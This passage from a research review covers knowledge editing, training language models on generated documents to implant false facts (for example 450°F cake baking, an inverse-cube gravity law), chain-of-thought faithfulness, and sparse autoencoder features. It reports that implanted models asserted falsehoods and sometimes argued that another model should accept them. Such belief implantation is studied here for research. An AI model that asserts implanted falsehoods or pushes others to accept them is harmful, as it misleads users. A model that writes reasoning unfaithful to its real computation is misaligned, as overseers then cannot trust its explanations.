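Researchers also disagree about what keeps a model stable through a long series of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to distortion of the dominant directions in the weight matrices, and its method filters out the parts of an edit that interfere with them. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes stability to a normalisation step that several successful methods share, and reports that removing it causes immediate collapse.

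### Training on documents

The alternative to editing a fact directly is to train the model on many texts that present the fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with stating the fact in the prompt. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, another language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

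One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit often produced only one consequence of a fact. Prompting worked on these tasks, but the model usually stopped asserting the false fact when another model argued against it. Document training usually worked both on the tasks and in the arguments, where the model sometimes argued that the other model should accept the false fact.

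Training a model to believe a false claim worked less well when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A user might find it easier to correct a real mistake, since a true fact fits the rest of what the model has learned, but this experiment tested false claims.

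Document training and ChainEdit both include the consequences of a fact in the training material, so the model does not have to derive them all from one changed sentence. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) takes this further by teaching new facts through stories and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Over five batches of edits, performance on earlier batches declined only modestly. If someone can write the rule, a logical rule is a much shorter way to state consequences than 40,000 documents.

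### Written reasoning

The most familiar explanation of a language model's answer is the reasoning it writes beforehand, called a chain of thought. This reasoning is faithful if the written steps led to the answer, but Kassner and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. In their experiments, before the solver intervened, the model rejected a rule's conclusion in 12% to 14% of the cases where it accepted the premises.

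Slocum and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would correct an implanted belief. They implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and told it to examine its knowledge critically, using up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). The extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one example, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Once it had settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. Much of the later text may therefore justify a conclusion the model had already reached. Researchers could test this directly by changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

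Written reasoning can still help a person find a mistake, because anyone who reads "450°F" can see what is wrong. Correcting the mistake is harder, because editing the text, much like overwriting a value in a concept bottleneck model, changes one answer but not the weights. Slocum and colleagues also told the document-trained models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, but this only slightly weakened the implanted beliefs.

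D'Avila Garcez objects for a different reason, arguing that a chain of thought is trial and error and can fail when only the names in a problem change. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, cite similar tests from 2025, in which accuracy fell on mathematics problems logically the same as the originals. Those tests measured the accuracy of earlier models, not whether the written steps were faithful.

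Mättas and colleagues count written reasoning as neural-symbolic only if it produces something that a program runs or checks, such as a database query. A formal proof is the clearest case. If a proof checker accepts it, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, however the model found the proof. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning is faithful to the model's actual computation, though faithfulness still matters to anyone who wants to know how the model works.

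### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder could supply some of the missing vocabulary. It is a second network that describes a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions d_i, called features, each with a strength f_i of zero or more. Training typically minimises

(distance between x and Σ f_i d_i)² + λ × Σ f_i

The second term favours descriptions with few active features. In the earlier layer, the two units have activities of 2.0 and 0.5. If the only directions are the units themselves, the strengths add up to 2.5. A single direction of (0.97, 0.24) reproduces the activity almost exactly with a strength of 2.06, so training favours it. In practice, a layer has thousands of directions, and a person or another model names each one from the texts that activate it.

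The strength of a feature could ground a predicate in a logical rule. Users would not have to collect examples of the concept first, and the list of features might include a cue that nobody suspected. But a feature's name is a guess about what it detects, so users would have to test it on new texts, as they would a linear probe. A rule that uses a misnamed feature has the same weakness as one with a reasoning shortcut.

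Slocum and colleagues used an autoencoder to examine a probe they had trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe responded to features for truth and falsehood, as expected, but also to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a statement seemed. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, which may explain why the probe responded to how normal a statement seemed. A user who had named this probe "true" and put it into a rule would have been partly testing whether statements sounded ordinary, so the features were useful for checking what the symbol meant. But the experiment covers only one probe, and the researchers did not change the features to see whether the model's answers would change or to correct a belief.

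### Leading models

These experiments used models of modest size. Constraint training and the 10,000-edit series used at most 8 billion weights, REFLEX used 11 billion, and document training used 70 billion. Slocum and colleagues found that document training works at least as well in larger models, but they caution that its effect on much more capable systems is uncertain.

Symbolic methods already play a large part in the most capable models, though mostly not to revise their beliefs. Marra and colleagues report that developers use solvers and proof checkers both while a model runs and as a source of training signals. If a checker rejects a proof, training can make similar mistakes less likely without anyone reading out or revising a belief. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which gives zero probability to any output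 that would break a constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language. This can guarantee that a program is grammatical, but not that it does what the user wanted.

A full revision cycle would involve extracting a mistaken rule from a language model, having a person correct it, retraining the model and checking what else has changed. The experiments described here each cover only part of this cycle. Calanzone and colleagues train on rules but do not extract any. REFLEX extracts rules and reasons about them but leaves the weights unchanged. ChainEdit changes the weights but takes its candidate rules from a database.
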